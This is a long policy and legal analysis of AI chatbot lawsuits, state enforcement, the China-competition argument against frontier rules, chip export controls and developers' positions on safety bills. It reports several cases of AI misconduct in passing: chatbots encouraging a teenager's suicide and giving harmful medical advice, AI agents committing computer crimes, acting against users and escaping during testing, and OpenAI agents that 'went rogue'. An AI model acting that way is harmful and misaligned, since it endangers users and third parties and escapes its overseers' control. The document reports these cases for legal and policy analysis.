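*Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out Megan Garcia's allegations about the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. He was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app's chatbots imitated people, including fictional characters and a supposed therapist. He became attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and told the chatbot he could "come home right now". It encouraged him, and he killed himself moments later.

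Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was a service and that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

Conway noted that courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. Judges had rejected product claims over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* for that reason. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had ruled that Lyft's app was a product when the plaintiff blamed its design for distracting a driver. Conway likewise ruled that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas its characters expressed.

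Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this line between design and content "illusory", because nobody can describe the app's defects without discussing what the app says. He has a point about some of the alleged defects. Garcia complained that the chatbots stuttered and insisted they were real people, behavior that is both a design choice and content. The lack of an age check is much easier to separate from content. The man taking a blood thinner would face the same problem, so he would do better to challenge the lack of a check for drug interactions than the sentence telling him ibuprofen was safe.

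Conway also let the negligence claim proceed. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it, and Conway thought Garcia had alleged enough to meet that test. Garcia also argued that the company's control over the app gave it a duty to prevent a suicide, as a hospital's custody of a patient can, but she had no authority for that argument. The foreseeable-risk test could also apply to a developer that releases a model it knows can help with weapons.

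### The free-speech defence

Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked in a 2024 Supreme Court opinion whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model selects what to remove from a website.

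Goldman thinks this was plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. He adds that Barrett was musing about a hypothetical in a non-binding opinion. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling "misses the mark". The critics are probably right that a chatbot's sentences are speech in some sense, and Conway left herself room to agree with them later. Even if she had, a court would still have had to decide whether the First Amendment protects a company's failure to check ages.

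Goldman argued that it does, because the government could not constitutionally require age checks online. A month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. That ruling weakens his argument but does not settle the matter for chatbots.

### Google's part and the settlement

Google had not made or distributed the app, but Conway allowed Garcia to pursue two theories of liability against it. The first was that Google had supplied a component. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, where both founders had worked, and that Google helped integrate it into the app. The second was that Google had knowingly assisted a wrong, because it provided computing services tailored to the start-up's needs after its own researchers had warned that users might read too much into such a model's words.

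Under the order, a component maker is liable only if its part was defective or it took a substantial role in the integration. That is narrower than Goldman fears. He worries that any company that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for what they make. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their models, and a developer that takes a substantial role in building a customer's risky product could be liable.

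Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the rest go to discovery. She also let Garcia drop Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties announced a settlement in principle on 7 January 2026, and Garcia formally ended the suit on 15 October. The terms are not in the court file, according to Moen, and three other families' suits against the company ended the same way that month. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges may adopt or reject it.

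The lawsuits had some effect without a verdict. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

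### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide. According to Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they alleged that ChatGPT had advised him on methods. OpenAI answered in November that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". His earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim by themselves, because a company can be liable in negligence for one cause among several, but a jury would have to decide how much the chatbot contributed.

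No jury has yet decided Raine. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with 11 other California cases against OpenAI, over the objections of Raine's father, and paused them all until a single judge was assigned. Coordination saves work because the cases share a defendant, a product and most of the legal questions. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, and the order did not decide who was right. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October and expected them to join the group.

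The newer cases go beyond suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that one family sued in the autumn of 2026 over the death of a woman with epilepsy, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. The claim resembles the blood-thinner example and may test how far courts will treat bad advice as defective design.

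Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence against third parties. OpenAI faces separate suits in state and federal court over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, who killed her and then himself. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit in favour of the state one, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He decided only that the two cases raised different questions.

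The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Of these cases, this one most resembles a catastrophe in which a criminal uses a model to hurt strangers. A ruling on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty would therefore be useful well beyond Florida, even if it did not bind other courts.

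### States as plaintiffs

Kentucky became the first state to sue over chatbot harm when it sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, eight more states did on 14 October, and Texas followed. California sued in November, so at least 11 states are now suing OpenAI.

Most of these suits rest on consumer-protection law. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge in the eight October complaints is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. This gives states an advantage over families who sue, because a state can usually prove deception without showing that the chatbot caused a particular death.

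The October complaints also cover AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Under California's AB 316, a developer can no longer avoid liability by blaming the agent's autonomy, but no court has yet decided what a developer owes the victims of an agent that escapes during a test. The Federal Trade Commission is looking into the same incidents and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

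### Section 230 and the social media cases

For most of the internet's history, Section 230 would have ended many such suits early, because it bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A chatbot's answer fits this rule poorly because no other person wrote it. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information is its provider, and a developer that trains and runs a model seems to qualify. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in a nonbinding remark during a Supreme Court argument in 2023. A developer could reply that the user's prompt produced the answer and that the model learned from other people's writing. That reply is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it composes its own advice.

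The two main defences are also in tension. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own expression strengthens its free-speech case but weakens any argument under Section 230 that somebody else provided them. Section 230 played no part in Conway's order. Goldman notes that by relying on users' right to receive the words, the defendants avoided having to say who had published them.

Plaintiffs had already found a way around both defences in lawsuits over social media addiction. In 2023 Meta, Google, TikTok's owner and others argued in federal court that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the claims against them. *ECF 430 Order granting and denying in part* records that the judge dismissed some product claims and kept others after considering each feature separately instead of the platform as a whole. Conway cited that ruling, and most chatbot complaints now challenge features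 such as flattery, memory and missing age checks.

Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the social media cases have also made states more willing to sue, particularly since Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026. Many of the October claims against OpenAI resemble the ones Meta had just settled. But in November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. AI companies will probably cite that decision if schools or hospitals sue them for the cost of dealing with harm to other people.

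### Why catastrophes are different

The chatbot cases have identifiable victims, saved conversations and a company that can pay at least something. A catastrophe might have none of these.

Causation would be the first difficulty. A plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *r*. Out of every *r* successful attacks, *r* − 1 would not have succeeded without the model, so the probability that it made the difference in any one of them is

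(*r* − 1) / *r*

This probability exceeds 50% only when *r* is above 2. In the trial with 153 novices, *r* was about 1.4, which gives a probability of 29%, but the top of its range, 2.62, gives 62%. Records of the attacker's conversations could be much stronger evidence than these averages, but the developer would have none if the attacker used an open-weight model on a private computer.

Even if a plaintiff proved causation, the company might be unable to pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs and potential litigation liabilities. It owed more than $50 million, and Disney's opening bid for its assets was $20 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If no one bid more, its creditors would recover less than 40 cents on the dollar on average.

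The same limit also weakens deterrence. A developer worth $500 billion might have a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so a safeguard that removed the risk would be worth up to that much to society. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year, even if every victim would win in court. A company that cared only about money would refuse to spend $100 million a year on the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though insurers also have limits on what they can pay. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who worked on the New York and Rhode Island bills, has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of catastrophe, so that developers pay for the risk while they can still afford to.

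Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical of suing to prevent an AI disaster. Federal courts generally require a plaintiff to face a concrete and imminent injury, and a small risk shared by everyone on Earth does not meet that requirement. Courts can act early when the threat is specific. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked after his former girlfriend said she was in immediate danger, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She could name the man and the account, which potential victims of an engineered pandemic could not do.

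### Whether courts adapt in time

Those who trust the courts can point to how quickly judges have extended old legal categories. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* describes courts increasingly allowing product claims against social media platforms, ride-hailing apps and chatbots, without help from legislators. Conway decided that an app could be a product seven months after Garcia filed suit. Congress has had the AI LEAD Act for longer than that without voting on it. In Europe, legislators had to pass a directive to make the same change.

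Courts have disagreed, however. In 2023 a California state judge thought Facebook was more like a service than a product, while the federal judge in the social media cases let some product claims proceed. Goldman cites an Illinois ruling, which Conway did not discuss, that rejected claims over the game platform Roblox on free-speech grounds. Appeals courts can resolve such conflicts only if cases reach them. A company can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so the resulting precedents may favour defendants more than the whole set of claims would justify.

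The courts have handled consumer harms reasonably well so far. They have let cases proceed toward discovery, and lawsuits helped change how at least one company treats children. The courts' slowness matters more for frontier models. Garcia's case lasted almost two years and ended without a ruling on the facts, and developers replaced their leading models several times in that period.

### Lawsuits and the demand for statutes

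The lawsuits seem to have increased the pressure for new laws, at least on chatbots. Garcia testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025 (Garcia, 2025), and Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, introduced the AI LEAD Act with Dick Durbin 13 days later. California enacted its companion chatbot law the following month. A court complaint gives legislators a named victim and a detailed account of what went wrong, which they rarely find in a report on catastrophic risk.

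Litigation also gives companies a reason to want statutes that limit their liability. Goldman called Conway's ruling dangerous for the whole AI industry and wondered whether the ban on state AI laws then before Congress might reduce the risk. The liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected developers from the large claims that courts are least able to handle.

There is less evidence that lawsuits have convinced legislators that new rules are unnecessary. Opponents of the AI LEAD Act can argue that families are already winning settlements under existing law, and that argument will get stronger if plaintiffs start to win trials. But the officials with the most experience of suing AI companies have not made that argument. Rob Bonta, for example, sued OpenAI under California's existing laws in November and is also promoting a bill to limit self-improving AI.

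## Competition with China as an argument against binding rules

A judge deciding whether a chatbot is a product has no reason to think about China. Legislators considering a bill on frontier models hear about China constantly, usually from people who want them to vote no. Spelled out, the argument against binding rules has four premises:

1. Binding rules slow American developers.
2. The American lead over China is small enough for the delay to matter.
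3. Losing the lead would be worse than the risk the rules reduce.
4. No rule or agreement would bind China.

People who use the argument rarely defend all four premises, and how well the premises hold up depends a good deal on the kind of rule.

### How the argument spread

Opponents of California's SB 1047 made a fairly mild version of this argument in 2024. Ion Stoica's prediction about foreign open models was one example. In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI asked for federal rules that would "protect America's AI edge". The threat of Chinese competition seemed more real after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public models.

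Sam Altman testified in the Senate both before and after that release. In May 2023, when he proposed a licensing agency, he said the United States should regulate first and then work towards a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He admitted that this sounded naive. On 8 May 2025, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he treated foreign competition as a reason for restraint in domestic regulation rather than for diplomacy. He said the American lead was not large and opposed requiring government approval before AI systems are released.

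Vice President JD Vance told foreign governments in Paris on 11 February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and warned them against technology from authoritarian regimes. That May, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States would pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by describing a race for "global dominance". Under the plan, agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, but the government would also test frontier models for national security risks. In September, Senator Ted Cruz cited the race with China while promoting a "light" regulatory touch, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). President Trump used the race to argue for preemption in November,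 writing that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". While Hawley and Blumenthal argued for compulsory testing, the White House warned that heavy regulation would make the country less competitive with China, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The administration's position softened in 2026. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, officials who had dismissed the security risks for months began to take them seriously, which *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls a "remarkable shift." The model's hacking abilities made it harder to treat safety and national security as conflicting goals.

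### Europe's version

Europeans fear falling behind both the United States and China. Days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, President Emmanuel Macron of France said Europe could regulate faster than its competitors but would then "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". Europe was already behind, and he worried that the rules would stop it from catching up.

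However, OpenAI and DeepSeek owe the same duties in the EU as Mistral. A European developer is at a disadvantage only if it depends more on European customers or is small enough for fixed costs to be a burden. Both may be true of Mistral. But Mistral was initially below the compute threshold for the evaluation duty, so in 2023 the competition argument was much weaker against that duty, the rule most concerned with catastrophic risk, than against the rest of the Act.

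### How much rules slow a developer

Few good public estimates exist of what frontier laws cost a large company. One official figure comes from the Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal, which would have required developers to report quarterly on large training runs and safety tests. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and estimated they would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year complying. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year for the whole industry, or about 0.24% of the $417 million training run in the earlier example.

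Testing and audits cost more than filling in forms. A "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years. If testing and audits cost it $30 million a year, they would make up at most 0.9% of that spending. Much of this wouldn't be new spending, since the leading companies already test their models. Differing state rules would add to the cost, and Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation between states "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers".

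Release dates also provide a rough test of whether binding rules slow developers down. The EU's evaluation duty has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. Anthropic, which both laws cover, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and by December it led the public rankings with Fable 5.2. It might have moved faster without the laws, but there is little sign of a serious delay.

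Delays are a bigger worry than compliance costs. If a rule kept a finished model off the market for a month, its developer would lose sales and user feedback, and possibly its place in the rankings. Whether that matters for the race with China depends on how far ahead the Americans are.

### The size of the lead

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a single index of benchmark scores. For each leading open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The closed model Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2 scored 368.

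The gap, measured on the day a Chinese model came out, has shrunk from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These are only three releases, and the gap widens again between releases, so it had grown from 64 days in early November to 93 by December.

The gap differs on other measures. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so the private figure may be more accurate. On another index, though, Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly outscored Fable 5.1. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

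None of these figures exactly measures the gap between the United States and China. Raschka counts only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies are holding back stronger models, the real lead is longer, though Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. Benchmarks also don't measure how many chips a country has or how widely its businesses and armed forces use AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the 2025 Senate hearing that worldwide adoption would decide the race, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as more about economics than ability.

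Following is also easier than leading. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If Chinese developers learn from American releases, delaying those releases slows Chinese developers too, so a three-month lag does not mean that China would take the lead three months after an American pause.

If the public lead over China is 93 days, a disclosure law would not shorten it. A rule that held each finished model for 30 days would cut it to 63 days, but the loss would not grow with each release as long as the company could train the next model in the meantime. If the next training run had to wait for approval of the last model, the company would lose 30 days every generation, and after four generations the 120-day loss would exceed the whole lead. A cap on computing power or a ban on self-improving AI would affect the research itself,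 so the China argument is strongest against those.

### Whether losing the lead would be worse

People who fear a Chinese lead usually have military power and surveillance in mind. Those are serious dangers, and nobody can put a reliable number on them. But the comparison doesn't depend only on how bad each outcome is. If a rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *p* and raises the chance of losing the lead by *q*, and if losing the lead is *k* times as bad as the catastrophe, the rule is worth having when

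*p* > *k* × *q*

Suppose *k* is 10. A rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of losing the lead by less than 0.05 percentage points. Someone can therefore think a Chinese victory would be far worse than an accident and still support a rule that hardly slows anyone. The same arithmetic is a problem for supporters of disclosure laws, since a law that changes very little may also have a *p* close to zero.

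Safety rules can also protect the lead over China, for example by making developers guard their models against theft. A stolen model would immediately erase a three-month lead. An accident could also turn the public against the technology. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012, though orders for reactors had been falling before the accident, so it was not the only cause.

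### What already binds Chinese developers

China has binding AI rules, and in one respect they are stricter than anything in the United States. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reliable. A national standard from April 2025, which is formally only recommended, lists 31 kinds of risk and sets specific criteria for the tests.

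These rules mainly deal with political content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, acknowledge that preventing catastrophes is not the rules' main purpose. They want Beijing to also require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain frontier safety policies, similar to the frameworks California requires.

Chinese official interest in catastrophic AI risk has grown, mostly in non-binding documents. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model policy with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop an AI model's development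 or release.

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models before release, and five more signed an updated version the next summer. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but has not published the results. Moonshot was more open about Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights.

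Chinese developers do face binding rules, but no Chinese law requires what California or the EU requires. China and the United States also have no agreement to limit frontier models. China signed the declaration at the Paris summit where Vance spoke, while the United States and Britain refused, but the declaration was not binding. A binding treaty would need some way to check what each side was training.

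The lack of a treaty matters more for some dangers than for others. Suppose an American law stops a company from releasing a model that helps people make pathogens. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model three months later, the law has only delayed access to that capability by three months. The delay may still be useful, for example to vaccine makers. By contrast, a domestic rule reduces the danger of an American model escaping from an American laboratory, whatever China does.

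### The same rivalry as a reason to restrict chips

Rivalry with China has also produced some of the toughest technology restrictions in American law. The Biden administration limited sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025 it issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of chips most of them could buy. The rule also required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

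Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing those sales case by case. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200 chips in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

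Selling powerful chips to China is hard to reconcile with the case against safety rules. If the United States can make these sales without losing too much ground to its rival, it can presumably also require a few weeks of testing. This is so even if the usual defence of the sales is right, and they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny customers to Chinese chip makers.

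Many members of Congress wanted stricter limits. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American customers priority for advanced chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, tried again in July 2026 and got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House version had no such provisions. China objected that US chip curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

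The House came to support limits on chip exports in the autumn, after a scandal over a former executive at one of Nvidia's customers. US officials reportedly suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that consensus on limiting exports was growing, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval leaders needed to include three measures in the final defence bill.

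| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, limit remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls |

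Congress had not passed the final bill by 5 December. On the day Scott gave his approval, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Export controls and safety rules can support each other. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in April 2025 that if democracies had a clear lead, they might "spend" part of it on understanding their models better before going further. A 30-day hold would use up about a third of a 93-day lead but only a ninth of a nine-month one. However, American companies also race each other, and one that slows down for safety may lose customers to an American rival. A rule that applied to all of them would remove that problem.

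It is also unclear how much lead the export controls preserve. Moonshot came within 64 days of the public frontier despite four years of restrictions. Chip smuggling, remote access to chips and better training methods may each explain part of that. Without the controls, the gap might be even smaller.

### Where the argument prevailed

The main cases don't support the idea that invoking China is enough to defeat a safety bill.

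| Measure | Who invoked foreign competition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2023 | Opponents of binding duties on models | Enacted, with the duties limited to larger models |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opponents, including OpenAI | Vetoed |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Supporters of the ban | Removed, 99–1 |
| SB 53, 2025 | Supporters of overriding state laws | Enacted |
| Preemption in the defence bill, 2025 | Trump, in favour of preemption | Left out |
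| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Supporters of a single federal standard | Enacted with five votes against |
| Chip controls, 2026 | Supporters of the controls | Agreed for the defence bill |

The veto of SB 1047 is the best candidate for a case where the China argument succeeded, but Newsom's veto message did not mention China. His concern for California's AI industry was at least as much about companies moving to other states as about Chinese competition. Licensing had also stalled before DeepSeek's R1 made the Chinese threat seem urgent, though the China argument probably helped keep licensing off the agenda in 2025.

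AI companies had joined the administration in warning that conflicting state laws would hold them back in competition with China, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, but OpenAI and Anthropic weakened that argument by endorsing SB 315 in Illinois. The argument also did little to unite Republicans on preemption, because it did not address the concerns of those who wanted to protect their own states' laws.

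The China argument may have more influence on federal bills that never get a vote. Committee leaders don't have to explain why they haven't taken up a bill, and competition with China gives them a respectable reason not to. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill has gone more than a year without a vote, but so have many bills unrelated to China.

Even for the chip controls, rivalry with China was not a sufficient argument. Banks made much the same case for the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and lost to opposition from Nvidia and the White House. A year later he could also point to the spy scandal and growing evidence of smuggling, and Huang told him at the hearing that Nvidia supported his new bill.

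## Company positions, campaign money, public opinion and AI incidents

Nvidia's change of position on chip controls may have mattered more than any argument about China. AI developers have also changed their positions on safety bills, usually after legislators amended the bills. Campaign money, public opinion and a series of alarming incidents are the other common explanations for why some bills passed and others failed.

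### What the companies said

The table covers four developers and Andreessen Horowitz, the most outspoken investor. A dash means the company took no prominent position of its own.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Federal bills (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for another way to comply, then welcomed the law | Welcomed it at signing | Supported before passage | Praised parts of the House draft and asked for mandatory rules |
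| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed before the final votes | Welcomed it at signing | Supported before passage | Asked for mandatory testing and a power to block releases |
| Google | Said it would make California unattractive for AI | Apparently neutral | — | No comment | — |
| Meta | Said it would deter innovation | Called it "a positive step" after signing | Opposed through trade groups | No comment | — |
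| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised it after signing | Suggested it might be unconstitutional | — | Had asked in 2025 for federal rules to take the lead |

A company can stay silent while its trade association opposes a bill, so the dashes and "no comment" entries don't show that Google and Meta were indifferent. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, the Chamber of Progress, which lists Google and Andreessen Horowitz as partners, opposed SB 315. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the audit requirement "critically flawed" and said that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk".

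### Whether support followed the cuts

The best evidence on this comes from California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025 that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The last change probably explains why the Hugging Face attack a year later fell below California's reporting threshold.

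Legislators amended the bill on 5 September, and Anthropic endorsed it three days later. Anthropic (2025) welcomed the change from the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. But it also wanted developers to publish more detail about their tests, and regulators to be able to update the rules. Legislators had just made updating the rules harder, so Anthropic evidently didn't want everything they had cut.

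OpenAI's position is less clear. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, did not mention SB 53 in his 11 August letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to federal testing, so the proposal could have exempted it from any state duty that went beyond those arrangements.

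This may be why accounts of OpenAI's position differ. GovTech lists OpenAI and Meta among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents", while Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) says most companies stayed neutral. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path towards harmonisation with the federal government (Lima-Strong, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, 2025). A year later, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That is true of its position after the signing, but the August letter is hard to read as support.

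Events in New York followed the same order. By the time Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she had an agreement to replace most of it with California's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the act when she signed it, according to IAPP. Tech:NYC, one of the groups through which Meta had opposed the bill, called the alignment with California "a positive step" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that some safety advocates complained that the changes had considerably weakened the bill.

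Illinois is the exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, according to Capitol News Illinois, although its audit requirement went further than anything in the California and New York laws. OpenAI had a strategic reason to support the bill. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing, so OpenAI's Lehane turned to winning matching laws state by state, a plan he calls "reverse federalism". *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) likewise reports that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois legislators to help create a de facto national standard.

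The plan also limits the role OpenAI wants states to play. In July, Lehane (2026) warned against "policy creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Under that limit, states could require audits of whether a company follows its own framework, but probably not of whether its models are safe.

The evidence that companies shaped these laws is strong, because an official analysis says legislators made the cuts in response to opposition. It is less clear that company support got the bills enacted. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after Wiener granted many of Anthropic's requests. But each of the three frontier laws had the public support of at least one leading developer when the governor signed it.

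### What OpenAI asked for in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, notes that the call came after some of the company's own agents had gone rogue. The text is by Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked for:

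- common testing and independent assessment of the most capable models;
- stronger cybersecurity;
- clear rules on reporting incidents;
- shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself.

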